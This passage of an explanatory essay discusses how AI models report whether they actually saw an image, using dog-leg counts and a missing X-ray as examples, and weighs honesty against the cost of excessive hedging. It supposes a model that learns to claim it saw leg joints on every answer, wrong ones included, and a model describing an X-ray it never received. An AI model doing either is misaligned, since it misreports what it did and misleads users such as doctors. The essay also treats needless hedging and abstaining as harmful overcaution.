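Each report is honest if it matches how the model reached its answer. Training a model to write in this style wouldn't guarantee that. A model could learn to add "I can see where each leg joins the body" to every answer, including the wrong ones, which would make its mistakes more convincing. Developers would have to test the model's claims about what it saw as well as its counts, for instance by checking whether the positions it describes match the picture and whether its count changes when a leg is removed from the picture.

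For the X-ray, suppose the user has described three days of fever and a cough, and that these symptoms make pneumonia about 40% likely:

> No X-ray came through with your message, so I can't tell you what it shows. From the symptoms alone, the chance of pneumonia is perhaps 40%, but an X-ray could raise or lower that a lot. Could you try attaching it again?

The user still gets the model's inference, but won't mistake it for a reading of the film. If a program needs a single number, its developer can allow a value that means "no image received", so the model doesn't have to either break the format or invent a measurement.

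### The cost in length and needless doubt

The dog reports are around fifty words long, but most people want a one-word answer, and there is real pressure to shorten answers. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it said that the new version cut unnecessary caveats and dead ends, and that the change reflected user feedback.

Warnings also become less useful when there are too many of them. Suppose 10 pictures in 1,000 show a five-legged dog, and a model expresses doubt about nine of those and about 2% of the ordinary ones. It then raises about 29 doubts, and nearly a third are justified, so they are worth checking. If it expresses doubt about 20% of the ordinary pictures, it raises about 207, and only one in 23 is justified. Most users would stop reading them, including the nine that are justified. If the model hedges every answer, its hedges don't help users decide which pictures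 to check.

Unnecessary hedging can also do harm. A doctor who gets a hedged reading of a clear X-ray may order an unnecessary second scan. OpenAI's order of preference accounts for this by ranking a confident right answer above a hedged one, and grading with a confidence target also discourages needless abstaining.

The drawback is much smaller for a missing input, because the extra sentences appear only when the input is missing. A model could wrongly deny receiving a picture that did arrive, but software can rule that out almost completely. Describing an X-ray the model never received seems to give the user nothing that would justify leaving out the words "no X-ray came through".

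When asked how many legs the dog has, a model could avoid most of the extra words by mentioning its source only when the user would otherwise assume a different one. If it counted the legs, it can just answer "four" or "five", because the user will assume it counted. If it relied on what dogs usually have, it can say "probably four, but I can't see the legs clearly", which is eight words longer than "four". This works only if the model can tell the two situations apart. A model that misreads a picture without detecting any conflict will still answer "four" with no warning.
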